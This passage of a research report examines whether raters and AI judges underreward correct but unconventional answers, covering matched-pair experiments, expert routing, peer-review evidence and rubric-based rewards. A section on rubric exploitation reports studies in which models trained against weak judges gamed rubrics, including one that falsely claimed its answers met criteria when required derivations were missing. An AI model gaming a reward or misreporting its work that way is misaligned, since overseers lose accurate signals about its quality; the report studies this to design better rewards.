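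Raters should also penalize a correct answer much less if it includes a demonstration they can check. Sharma and colleagues found that the preference model used to train Claude 2 chose a persuasive falsehood over a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred the correction, although it still chose the falsehood 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. However, the explained corrections were also longer, and an AI wrote them, whereas people wrote the bare ones. A fair test would compare a real demonstration with equally long text that proves nothing. If both gained the same number of votes, raters would be rewarding length.

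Automatic checking, such as running tests or checking a proof, should remove the effect of raters' dislike of strange-looking answers, provided the check is right. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that AI graders given a deliberately false reference solution gave some correct answers almost no marks because they differed from it. Likewise, a program that compares answers with a stored solution will always reject the correct answer if the answer key contains the popular wrong one.

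| Correct answer | Predicted effect and reason | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts common belief | Lower: it looks like an error, and raters search it harder for faults | Moderate: reviewer experiments and a near-direct test on raters | Equal accuracy when popular belief is right and when it is wrong |
| Uses an unfamiliar method | Lower: it takes more effort to follow | Moderate for teachers, weak for raters | Equal shares for familiar and unfamiliar methods |
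| Rejects a premise or reports that a task is impossible | Lower: it looks unhelpful | Mixed for premises, indirect for impossible tasks | Usual accuracy on both |
| Combines distant fields | Lower: few raters can follow every part | Weak, from peer review | No penalty among raters who know only one field |
| Has a small visible flaw | Lower: raters notice a slip more easily than a false fact | Fairly strong for language mistakes | Correcting the slip changes nothing |
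| Is brief or properly hedged | Lower: it looks incomplete or unsure | Fairly strong, but partly a matter of taste | Equal shares when the extra words or confidence add nothing true |
| Is mildly novel | Equal or higher: it is interesting and still believable | Moderate for reviewers, but typicality results disagree | Raters prefer the standard version |
| Puts unusual content in a familiar frame | Higher than in an unusual frame: raters can follow it | Moderate, mostly from journals | Changing the frame changes nothing |
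| Includes its own demonstration | Little penalty: raters can check it | Moderate, from a preference model | Padding of equal length helps as much |
| Passes automatic checking | No penalty: no rater is involved | Strong if the check is right | Correct unusual answers fail the check more often |

### An experiment with matched pairs

To measure the effect of a single departure from convention, researchers could write two correct answers to the same question that differ only in that departure. The answers would match in style, clarity and, except in a test of brevity, length. For the farmyard question, one answer would use equations and the other would use the standing rabbits, each in about 60 words. Raters with no preference would choose each answer half the time.

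*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) describes a similar comparison for pictures. People saw two images in random order, one that matched a description and a more typical one that didn't, and chose between them. Their instructions warned them not to favour an image for being common or realistic. Researchers who want to know how raters normally behave should leave out such a warning.

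Two correct answers to the same question can't contradict each other, so testing whether raters underreward unpopular conclusions requires a pair of questions. The first could ask whether two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday. The correct answer is yes, because the chance is about 51%, though many people expect it to be much lower. The second could ask whether one of the other 22 people is more likely than not to share your birthday. The correct answer is no, as most people would guess, because the chance is only about 6%. Raters would see a right and a wrong answer to each question, all with short calculations. If they did worse on the questions with surprising answers across many such pairs, popular belief would be a likely cause. The same approach would work for false premises.

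The researchers would randomly give some raters one minute per pair and others ten. They would tell a third group beforehand that both answers are correct, to measure how much of the preference is taste. For example, if informed raters chose the rabbit answer 48% of the time and raters with one minute chose it 40% of the time, taste would account for 2 points of the 10-point shortfall from 50%, and underrewarding for the other 8. If raters with ten minutes also chose it 48% of the time, lack of time would explain the underrewarding.

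Even a fall from 50% to 45% would matter. It corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.2, but at β = 0.1, ideal training would cut the odds of the unusual answer to about a seventh of what they were. The number of judgements needed to detect such a fall is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) / (0.50 − 0.45)]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

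The formula is for independent judgements, but judgements of the same pair usually aren't independent. If ten raters judged each pair and their choices correlated at 0.1, the experiment would need 780 × (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 1,480 judgements. Using more pairs with fewer raters each would reduce this number and make the result less dependent on a few badly matched pairs. Judgements by the same person are also related, so the analysis should allow for differences between people as well as between questions, as Nahar and colleagues did.

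Comparing time limits takes more data, because the researchers have to estimate a share for each group. To distinguish 45% with one minute from 50% with ten, they would need about 1,560 independent judgements in each group. This is affordable for a single departure. Nahar and colleagues paid participants about $1,800 in total for nearly 10,800 ratings of single answers, and the median participant took less than 17 minutes. Paying raters for ten minutes per pair would cost much more.

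If 780 independent judgements split evenly, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46.5% to 53.5%. That would be good evidence against a fall to 45%, but not against a fall to 47%. With ideal training at β = 0.1, a fall to 47% would still cut the odds by about 70%.

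## Would sending answers to experts help?

Many of the predicted mistakes come from raters who can't tell whether an answer is right, so a developer could send each comparison to someone who can. Large conferences already match thousands of papers at a time with specialists, and researchers have studied how specialists judge work close to their own.

### How conferences match papers to reviewers

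When there are too many papers to assign by hand, software scores how well each reviewer suits each paper. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, describe the three usual ingredients. T is the similarity between the paper's text and the reviewer's own publications, K is the overlap between the subject areas that the authors and the reviewer selected, and B is the reviewer's bid, which states how much they want to review the paper. NeurIPS 2016 combined them as

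score = (0.5T + 0.5K) × 2^B

so raising a bid by one doubled the score. Organisers usually choose such formulas by looking over a few of the resulting assignments.

A program then finds the assignment with the highest total score, while giving each paper enough reviewers, limiting each reviewer's workload and avoiding conflicts of interest. *Reviewer assignment problem* (2023), a survey of these methods, contrasts this with ranking the reviewers for each paper separately and taking the top few. The difference matters when experts are scarce. Suppose Ana scores 0.9 for paper 1 and 0.8 for paper 2, while Ben scores 0.7 for paper 1 and 0.1 for paper 2. Each can review one paper. Giving Ana paper 1 leaves Ben with paper 2, which he is poorly qualified to judge, for a total of 1.0. Giving Ana paper 2 and Ben paper 1 totals 1.5.

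Some conferences assign papers partly at random to stop dishonest reviewers from arranging to get their friends' papers. Saveski and colleagues used this randomness to estimate how other assignment rules would have performed at AAAI 2022, an AI conference with 8,450 papers. If a reviewer had a 50% chance of getting a paper under the actual rule but a 25% chance under another, that review counts half as much when estimating the other rule's results. They estimated that relying more on the similarity between a paper's text and a reviewer's past work would have raised the expertise and confidence that reviewers reported. But confident reviewers can be wrong, and the study didn't measure whether their reviews would have been more accurate.

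### Matching raters to answers

For AI feedback, a developer would classify each prompt by subject and difficulty, estimate which raters could check the answers, and send them the comparison. Generalists or AI judges would handle the other comparisons. Most raters have no publications to compare with a prompt, so the developer would have to judge their expertise by their degrees, work experience or, better, results on questions with known answers.

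Raters can also turn down comparisons, which works like a reviewer's bid on papers. The 51 lawyers who judged AI-written answers for *JudgmentBench* (2026) could skip tasks outside their expertise. This helps only if raters recognize when they lack the expertise to judge an answer. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor, told Marilyn vos Savant that her correct answer to the Monty Hall problem was wrong, and he is unlikely to have skipped that problem as a rater.

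The prompt alone can be a poor guide to who should judge the answers. A question about the medians of a triangle looks like geometry, but a proof that puts weights at the corners needs a rater who knows some mechanics. Conferences match reviewers to the paper itself, and a developer should likewise consider both answers when choosing a rater. A base model's probabilities could help by flagging pairs in which one answer is much less typical than the other. Many of the flagged answers would be nonsense, but a specialist can often reject those quickly.

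Developers also don't always need experts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) suggests choosing raters for their expertise when their ratings serve as evidence about facts. For questions of taste, such as which of two birthday poems is more charming, the people who will read the poems are better judges.

### Specialists know more and have favourites

The best evidence on specialists' judgement comes from the NIH. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that reviewers there were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

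An earlier version, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), explains the method. Li linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so closeness could reflect quality. Li therefore compared applicants considered at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary ones. Li measured the quality of both funded and rejected applications by counting citations to related papers that the applicants published soon afterwards, since much of the work was already done when they applied.

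Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But a close permanent member also made the committee over 50% more sensitive to an application's quality, according to Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013). The benefit of these reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

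Boudreau and colleagues' specialists instead gave lower scores to proposals near their own field. But they worked alone and judged anonymous proposals, while NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together. Li also measured closeness by citations, so the applicants close to a reviewer were those whose work the reviewer had already thought worth citing. Raters usually work alone and don't see an author's name, so specialist raters are probably more like Boudreau and colleagues' specialists. They can still recognise a method they use themselves, and may favour it.

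Boudreau and colleagues also found some evidence that specialists are more discerning. They ranked the 150 proposals twice, first by the score from the evaluator whose expertise was closest to each proposal and then by the average score from all its evaluators. A proposal's position differed by about 32 places on average between the two rankings. When they removed some of the noise from the specialists' scores, the rankings moved further apart, but only for strong proposals. This suggests that specialists notice subtle differences between good proposals, although nobody knows which proposals were the best. Li's citation counts are a more direct check on quality, but they favour work that became popular. Neither study shows that specialists recognise correct work that their field rejects.

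### Junior and senior reviewers

Senior experts are the scarcest and most expensive, so it would help if junior experts judged equally well. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports no significant difference between the scores of senior researchers, junior researchers and PhD students, despite junior reviewers' reputation for harshness. Each group wrote more than 3,000 reviews. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020) also found similar average scores across groups of reviewers at ICML 2020, a machine learning conference.

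Authors seem satisfied with junior reviewers too. *Blended PC Peer Review Model* (2025) describes a software conference where authors rated 70% of the reviews by junior reviewers as good or award-worthy. Only 16% of the authors who were asked could tell which review came from the junior reviewer.

None of this measures accuracy, because two groups can give the same average score while one misses far more errors, and authors tend to rate a review highly when it praises their paper. The junior reviewers also worked in the field, so the results suggest that a developer could hire doctoral students instead of professors, but not that it could hire people who don't know the subject.

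### When better checking outweighs severity

A specialist who is harsh on everything does no harm when judging both answers in a pair, but does when someone else scores the other answer. Suppose a specialist and an outsider each score one of two equally good answers, and the specialist scores 0.86 points lower on average, the gap that Boudreau and colleagues found between their closest and most distant evaluators. If random error gives the difference between the scores a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as in the earlier example, the specialist's score would be higher only Φ(−0.86/2.4), or 36%, of the time. A developer should therefore send both answers to the same rater.

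Extra severity towards unusual answers doesn't cancel out, but more accurate checking can make up for it. In the earlier example, 80% of usual answers and 20% of unusual ones are correct, which gives the usual answer a head start of 2.77 in log-odds. Suppose generalists' checks are right 70% of the time and specialists' 90%, but some specialists also mark down unfamiliar approaches. The table shows how much of the head start is offset when the unusual answer passes and the usual one fails.

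| Rater | Value of a pass and a fail | Head start of the usual answer | How often a correct unusual answer beats a wrong usual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 1.69 | 2.77 | 0% |
| Specialist | 4.39 | 2.77 | 81% |
| Specialist who deducts 1 | 4.39 | 3.77 | 81% |
| Specialist who deducts 2 | 4.39 | 4.77 | 0% |

The 81% is the chance that the specialist checks both answers correctly (0.9²). A moderate prejudice makes no difference here, but if the deduction exceeds 1.62, the specialist rejects every correct unusual answer, as the generalist does.

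### Preference data from specialists

In Wu and Aji's experiment, raters with master's degrees preferred correct answers to badly wrong ones far more reliably than crowdworkers did. The questions were general, and the gap should be wider on questions that need specialist knowledge.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset is one of the largest public attempts to use specialists. Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for questions not in English. These three categories make up 54% of the 40,476 comparisons, and generalists judged the rest. Raters could search the internet but not use AI tools.

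Reward models trained on this data scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two tests of whether a model picks the better answer. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from the specialists. A reward model trained only on the 18,638 general comparisons scored 77.1% on RM-Bench and 69.7% on JudgeBench, while one trained only on the 4,918 science and mathematics comparisons scored 78.4% and 68.9%. The specialists' labels produced similar scores with roughly a quarter of the data, which might mean that each label was more useful. But specialists and generalists judged different questions, which could also explain the difference.

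The code labels show that training on experts' judgments can still leave a reward model easily swayed by style. Wang and colleagues asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. The reward model trained on their labels chose the right answer in 94.0% of RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the right answer is longer or better formatted, but in only 52.2% of the hard pairs, where the wrong answer is. The model trained on general comparisons scored 67.5% on the hard pairs. Engineers may be very good at finding bugs, but a developer that wants them to reward correctness has to ask for that separately from style.

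Better tools may matter as much as better raters. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same raters label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set.

| What the raters had | Reward model's average score (71.0 without their labels) |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also guidelines written for each comparison | 72.1 |
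| Also search engines and AI assistants, with required checks | 74.2 |

In the last condition, raters had to look up factual claims and have an AI run any code. The three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the gain from unaided labels may be due to chance. The gain from checked labels is too large to be explained that way. A generalist with a search engine may therefore be a cheaper substitute for a specialist when the facts are online, though a search engine is less useful for judging an original argument.

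### Choosing which comparisons go to people

A developer can save specialists' time by asking them only when other raters disagree. For *OSReward* (2026), a dataset about AI systems that operate computers, three computer science graduate students judged each case independently, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. The process took roughly 800 hours.

Sending split votes to a specialist works well if raters are unsure but badly if they share a mistake. Suppose three raters each have a 40% chance of choosing a correct unusual answer, and a specialist who is right 90% of the time settles every split. All three raters are right 6.4% of the time and wrong 21.6% of the time, so the specialist sees the other 72% of cases. The final choice is right 0.064 + 0.72 × 0.9, or 71%, of the time, compared with 35% for a majority vote. But if each rater has only an 8% chance of being right,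 like the members of the public who wrote to vos Savant, all three are wrong 78% of the time and the specialist never sees those cases. The final choice is then right only about 20% of the time. To find shared mistakes, a developer would also have to send specialists a random sample of the pairs on which all the raters agreed.

AI can do the first round of labelling instead. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label all the pairs, then trained a reward model on those labels. Labels were more likely to be wrong when the reward model's scores contradicted them or supported them only weakly, so people checked such pairs. On two datasets of everyday preferences, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work.

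The method has two weaknesses with unusual answers. If the language model and the reward model both rate the popular wrong answer higher, a person is unlikely to see the pair. And when the reward model's scores very strongly contradict a label, Xu and colleagues reverse the label without asking anyone. Suppose the language model correctly picks an odd-looking proof. A reward model trained on thousands of ordinary answers may score that proof far below its rival, and the system would then replace a correct label with a wrong one.

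Liu and colleagues' method is safer because it starts from mistakes that people have confirmed. They tested the reward model on comparisons that people had checked, then searched for new comparisons similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about. They looked for eight if the model gave the right choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, and otherwise for 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so p = 0.6 led to four and p = 0.95 to one. An AI judge then labelled the new comparisons, using similar human-labelled ones as examples. This could find more answers that the reward model underrewards, but only if the checked comparisons already included some.

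How much of the remaining work AI judges can do is less clear. When Liu and colleagues used only AI judges to clean up their data, the reward model improved by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when people did it. Those judges date from mid-2025, and today's are stronger. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that reward models already outperformed non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best human labels could improve them further. This is a good reason to replace unaided generalists on ordinary comparisons, but a weaker reason to replace them on unusual answers, because AI judges also tend to favour predictable text.

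### When experts are the wrong judges

Someone who has spent years using the standard method may be the worst judge of an alternative. The future secondary school teachers in Flanders who preferred algebra may have done so partly because they knew their mathematics. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that specialists were especially hard on very novel work, but their test was imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 1.7 points, so specialists could have been up to 1.7 points harsher on the most novel proposals than on the least novel ones, beyond their usual severity.

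Asking several experts doesn't solve this if they all trained the same way. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement among raters, warns that similar experts may agree closely while reinforcing one another's biases. A developer could recruit specialists from rival schools of thought, or ask each one to look for specific errors instead of giving an overall preference. A specialist who dislikes the standing-rabbits solution but can't find a wrong step in it then has reason to doubt that the dislike reflects an error.

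Experts are also expensive. If a generalist's label cost $1 and a specialist's cost $40, to use invented prices, having specialists label 100,000 comparisons would cost $4 million. Sending a tenth of the comparisons to specialists and the rest to generalists would cost $490,000. How much this would help depends on how many of the correct unusual answers are in that tenth.

In some subjects, the AI now has more knowledge than the available experts. Many experts on the unit-distance conjecture, for example, would have struggled to check the counterexample. An expert's rejection is then weak evidence of an error. A developer would do better to ask the AI for a proof that a program can check, or a demonstration like the three points that refuted the Jacobian conjecture.

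### Which answers to send to experts

| Correct answer | Should an expert help? | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts common belief | Yes, unless experts share the belief | Someone who has studied the question |
| Uses an unfamiliar method | Yes if they know several methods, but it may backfire if they prefer one | Someone who doesn't depend on the standard method |
| Rejects a premise or reports that a task is impossible | Yes, because experts often know the relevant fact or proof | A specialist in the subject |
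| Combines distant fields | Only if experts cover every field involved | One specialist for each field |
| Has a small visible flaw | Probably, because experts can see the larger error in the other answer | Any specialist, with instructions to put correctness first |
| Is properly hedged | Yes, because experts know how uncertain the evidence is | A specialist in the subject |
| Is brief | Not much, because the right length depends on the reader | The intended readers, once someone has checked the facts |

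The evidence for these predictions is mostly indirect. The case for using experts is strongest for impossible tasks, because a mathematician who knows Wantzel's proof won't be fooled by a neat twelve-step method for trisecting any angle. Answers that combine distant fields need more than ordinary routing. If a geometer and a physicist each vote on the whole medians proof, both may reject it because of the half they don't understand. Each should check only their own half, and the proof should pass if both halves do. If each check is right 90% of the time, a correct proof would pass 81% of the time, whereas only 36% of generalists in the earlier example could follow it.

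## Would structured criteria help?

Many journals, funders and AI developers ask a judge to score work on a list of criteria instead of making one overall judgement. Such a list could protect an unconventional answer, because a judge who dislikes the answer would still have to give it credit for being correct. But a list that describes the features of a conventional answer would put an unconventional one at a greater disadvantage.

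### Question lists and checklists

In 2022, the publisher Elsevier began asking reviewers at 220 journals the same nine questions, including whether the statistics were appropriate and whether the data supported the conclusions. *Structured peer review* (Malički and Mehmani, 2024) examined 107 manuscripts from 23 of these journals. The two reviewers of a manuscript made the same recommendation 41% of the time, up from 31% at the same journals in 2019–2021. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 50%. The study also had no randomly chosen control group.

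The questions may also have made the reviews more complete. About half the reviewers added what looked like an ordinary report, and these reports typically covered only four of the nine topics. But reviewers still disagreed on the hardest matters. They agreed at least partly on the statistics of only 52% of the manuscripts, compared with 72% for structure and flow. None of the questions covered originality or importance, so the pilot can't show whether fixed questions help unusual work.

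Checklists have a weaker record. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials in which some reviewers got an email listing ten important items that clinical trial researchers often report badly. The 243 published trial reports adequately covered 69.3% of the items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they didn't. For the 178 published trial plans, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

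Other results are mixed. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT)* mentions a single-journal trial in which using a checklist during review seemed to improve manuscripts. *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* reports more later retractions when reviewers had only guiding questions than when they filled in a form or had no guidance. This pattern is hard to explain as an effect of structure and may reflect other differences between journals.

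A reminder may do little because a reviewer can ignore it. In AI feedback, a developer can calculate the reward from the checklist answers, so the items can't be ignored and have more influence, whether they are good or bad.

### Separate scores for novelty and soundness

For years, NIH grant reviewers scored five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. They then gave an overall impact score, weighing the criteria as they saw fit. For most research grant applications due since 25 January 2025, the NIH has used a simpler framework with three factors. Reviewers give one score for the importance of the research, which includes significance and innovation, and another for rigour and feasibility. They no longer score the researchers or their institution, and only say whether the expertise and resources are sufficient.

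The new framework is meant to reduce the influence of reputation, which matters little for AI answers. It still leaves the overall score to the reviewer's judgement. Wu (2023), in *Risk and Reward in Peer Review*, argues that this freedom lets reviewers give feasibility more weight than potential impact or novelty. Gallo and Schmaling's experiment supports this argument, because a good innovation score did not improve the overall score when the method looked risky.

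Reviewers' opinion of one aspect of a paper also affects how they score the others, as happened when Mahoney's reviewers disliked a paper's results. Scoring correctness separately therefore doesn't guarantee that reviewers will judge it independently.

### Scoring outcomes and their probabilities

*Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) proposes that grant reviewers no longer choose an overall score freely. Reviewers would name the project's main possible outcome, and a secondary one if there is one. They would then rate the value of each outcome from 0 to 100 and estimate its probability. For an experiment, the probability of the main outcome is the chance that the effect exists in nature times the chance that the method would detect it. A formula then combines the values and probabilities.

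If u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two outcomes and P₁ and P₂ are their probabilities, the expected value is

u₁P₁ + u₂P₂

For example, a safe project with an 80% chance of an outcome worth 25 has an expected value of 20. A risky project with a 20% chance of an outcome worth 90 and a 50% chance of a by-product worth 20 has an expected value of 18 + 10 = 28. The risky project has the higher expected value, although it will probably miss its main goal. Franzoni and Stephan's formula adds a term, (u₁ + u₂)P₁P₂, for the case where both outcomes happen. If P₁ and P₂ already include that case, as they do here, the added term counts it twice.

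Franzoni and Stephan call the benefits of their proposal untested and warn that it works poorly when reviewers know too little to estimate the probabilities. The proposal also can't correct a biased estimate. If a reviewer puts the chance of the risky project's main outcome at 2% instead of 20%, the project's expected value falls to 11.8, below that of the safe project.

A preference rater could similarly estimate how likely an answer is to be right and how useful it would be if it were right. An answer that the rater wrongly thinks is false would still score badly, but the developer could see why. An answer that raters consider unlikely but very valuable if true would be worth sending to an expert.

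### The weighting problem

Two reviewers who agree on every criterion can still give a paper different overall scores. Suppose both give it 9 for novelty and 5 for technical quality. If one gives novelty 70% of the weight and the other gives it 30%, their overall scores are 7.8 and 6.2. This is called commensuration bias, and it can get a novel paper rejected if its reviewers happen to care more about extensive experiments.

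One solution is to tell reviewers how to combine their scores. The organisers of AAAI 2013, an AI conference, tried this because they wanted "exciting but imperfect" papers to beat "safe but solid" ones. Reviewers scored each paper on eight criteria and were supposed to recommend a strong accept if it got a 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and no 1s. Many reviewers ignored the rule, and Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) point out in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* that a dull but clearly written paper could qualify under it.

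Noothigattu and colleagues instead learn a common rule from the reviews themselves. The rule f turns a list of criterion scores x into an overall score, and must never lower the overall score when a criterion score rises. Among all such rules, they choose the one that minimises

Σ |y − f(x)|

where y is the overall score the reviewer actually gave and the sum runs over all reviews. They then replace each reviewer's overall score with f(x). In a simplified setting, they prove that within the family of methods they consider, only this one meets three conditions. It keeps any score on which all reviewers agree, never ranks a paper below one with clearly worse recommendations, and gives reviewers no reason to misreport their opinions.

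They applied the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. It selected 79.2% of the 649 accepted papers and would have replaced the other 135 or so, but nobody knows whether the replacements were better.

Using a common rule to combine criterion scores removes differences in weighting but keeps any preference that most reviewers share. If five reviewers agree on a paper's criterion scores but give it overall scores of 4, 5, 5, 8 and 9, the learned rule in the simplified setting gives it the median, 5, so the high scores from the two who valued its novelty have no effect. An AI developer can do better by deciding how much correctness should count and having a program apply the weights. Raters couldn't ignore these weights as the AAAI reviewers did, though they could still misjudge correctness.

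### Rubrics as training rewards

AI developers now use rubrics in much this way, with an AI judge instead of a human reviewer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, which the model labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, these labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and the reward was

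reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. In another version, the judge read the rubric but gave a single overall score, which worked slightly better.

Gunjal and colleagues used different rewards to train a small model on medical questions, then tested it on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

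| What the AI judge used during training | Score on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

HealthBench uses rubrics, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy checklists. But rubric training also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, where that skill gives no advantage. The table also shows a danger for unconventional answers, because the best AI-written rubrics came from a single reference answer, which usually follows one method and reaches the conclusion its writer believes.

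### How models exploit rubrics

A model can learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak or a strong AI judge, then had three stronger AI judges check the results. With the weak judge, the share of newly earned credit that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

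Both training judges mistakenly gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, and accepted related points in place of the required ones. Models can also learn to influence the judge directly. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric even when the required derivation was missing. Late in training, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric no longer distinguished between the answers to those questions.

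Better judging doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model trained with a strong judge to the original model on medical questions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model for 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original for 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

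Criteria that reward an answer for including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that check its accuracy or penalise unwanted content made up only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues don't prove that this imbalance caused the decline, but it can make a short correct answer like "No, 7 × 13" score lower than a long one that mentions more of the listed points and gets one of them wrong.

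Researchers have begun to test defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some of the criteria at random during training, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives judges known biases to study how models find and exploit them. A similar experiment could give a judge a slight bias against unfamiliar methods and measure how quickly the trained model stops using them.

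### One solution, two rubrics

In the farmyard problem, 35 chickens and rabbits have 94 feet in total. The standing-rabbits answer correctly finds 12 rabbits and 23 chickens. Another answer sets up the usual two equations but makes a slip and gets 13 rabbits and 22 chickens. The table shows how both answers score under two invented rubrics that use Gunjal and colleagues' weights, with c for the number of chickens and r for the number of rabbits. The first rubric lists the expected steps, while the second scores the result separately from the method.

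| Criterion | Weight | Standing rabbits (correct) | Equations (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes c + r = 35 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Writes 2c + 4r = 94 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Uses substitution or elimination | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Finds 12 rabbits and 23 chickens | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Score on the expected-steps rubric | | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Finds 12 rabbits and 23 chickens | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Every step is valid, whatever the method | 1.0 | Yes | No |
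| Easy to follow | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Score on the result-and-method rubric | | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Under the expected-steps rubric, the wrong answer scores almost three times as high as the correct one, even though the judge applies every criterion perfectly. With ideal training at β = 0.1, the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one would fall to about 1% of their starting value.

Under the other rubric, the unusual solution still scores 0.43 for having the right result, well ahead of 0.13, even if the judge can't follow the standing-rabbits argument and gives it no credit for validity or clarity. Ideal training would then multiply the solution's odds by about 21.

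A less extreme version of this happened in a calculus course. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) tested an AI grader on quizzes with two rubrics, one that awarded points for particular steps and one that accepted any sound reasoning. One student correctly found the sum of an infinite series but used unclear, nonstandard notation. The AI gave the solution 2 points out of 3 under the step-based rubric and 3 under the flexible one. The human teaching assistant also gave it 3.

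Yu and colleagues took the higher of the two rubrics' scores for each solution, and this matched the teaching assistants' grades better than either rubric alone. The flexible rubric sometimes gave lower scores to solutions whose steps looked right individually but didn't fit together, so it wasn't simply more generous.

Taking the higher of two rubric scores is riskier in training than in a classroom. Suppose each rubric wrongly fails 20% of correct answers and wrongly passes 10% of incorrect ones, with independent errors. Accepting an answer that passes either rubric would cut wrongful failures to 4% but raise wrongful passes to 19%. A model in training could also exploit flaws in either rubric.

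### AI judges and unfamiliar text

An AI judge's preferences can affect how it applies a rubric. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) suggests that familiarity is the cause. AI judges gave higher scores than people did to text the judges found predictable, whether or not they had written it. This resembles the typicality bias in human ratings, so replacing human raters with AI judges may not remove that bias.

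These experiments tested overall judgements, and narrow criteria should leave less room for such preferences. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric helped AI judges of every size prefer physician-approved answers to deliberately altered ones, and helped the smallest judges most. But a rubric doesn't make a judge neutral. Yu and colleagues' AI grader sometimes took off points for disorganised or nonstandard presentation even after recognising that the solution was valid. They told it not to penalise style when the mathematics was correct.

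Overall error rates can hide this problem. On only 3.2% of criteria for medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge denied credit that the stronger judges would have given. If most of those errors fell on the few unusual answers, the judge could still be very unfair to them. The stronger judges are also AI models, so they may share the strong judge's bias toward familiar text.

There is less evidence on how AI reviewers treat novel papers. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's feedback with human reviews. GPT-4 was about a tenth as likely as human reviewers to comment on novelty, and about seven times as likely to comment on the implications of the research. These results may not apply to today's models, which are far more capable, and they don't show whether GPT-4 penalised novelty. A better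 test would give an AI reviewer pairs of equally sound papers, one with a familiar idea and one with a new idea, and compare the scores.

### Criteria that allow for other methods

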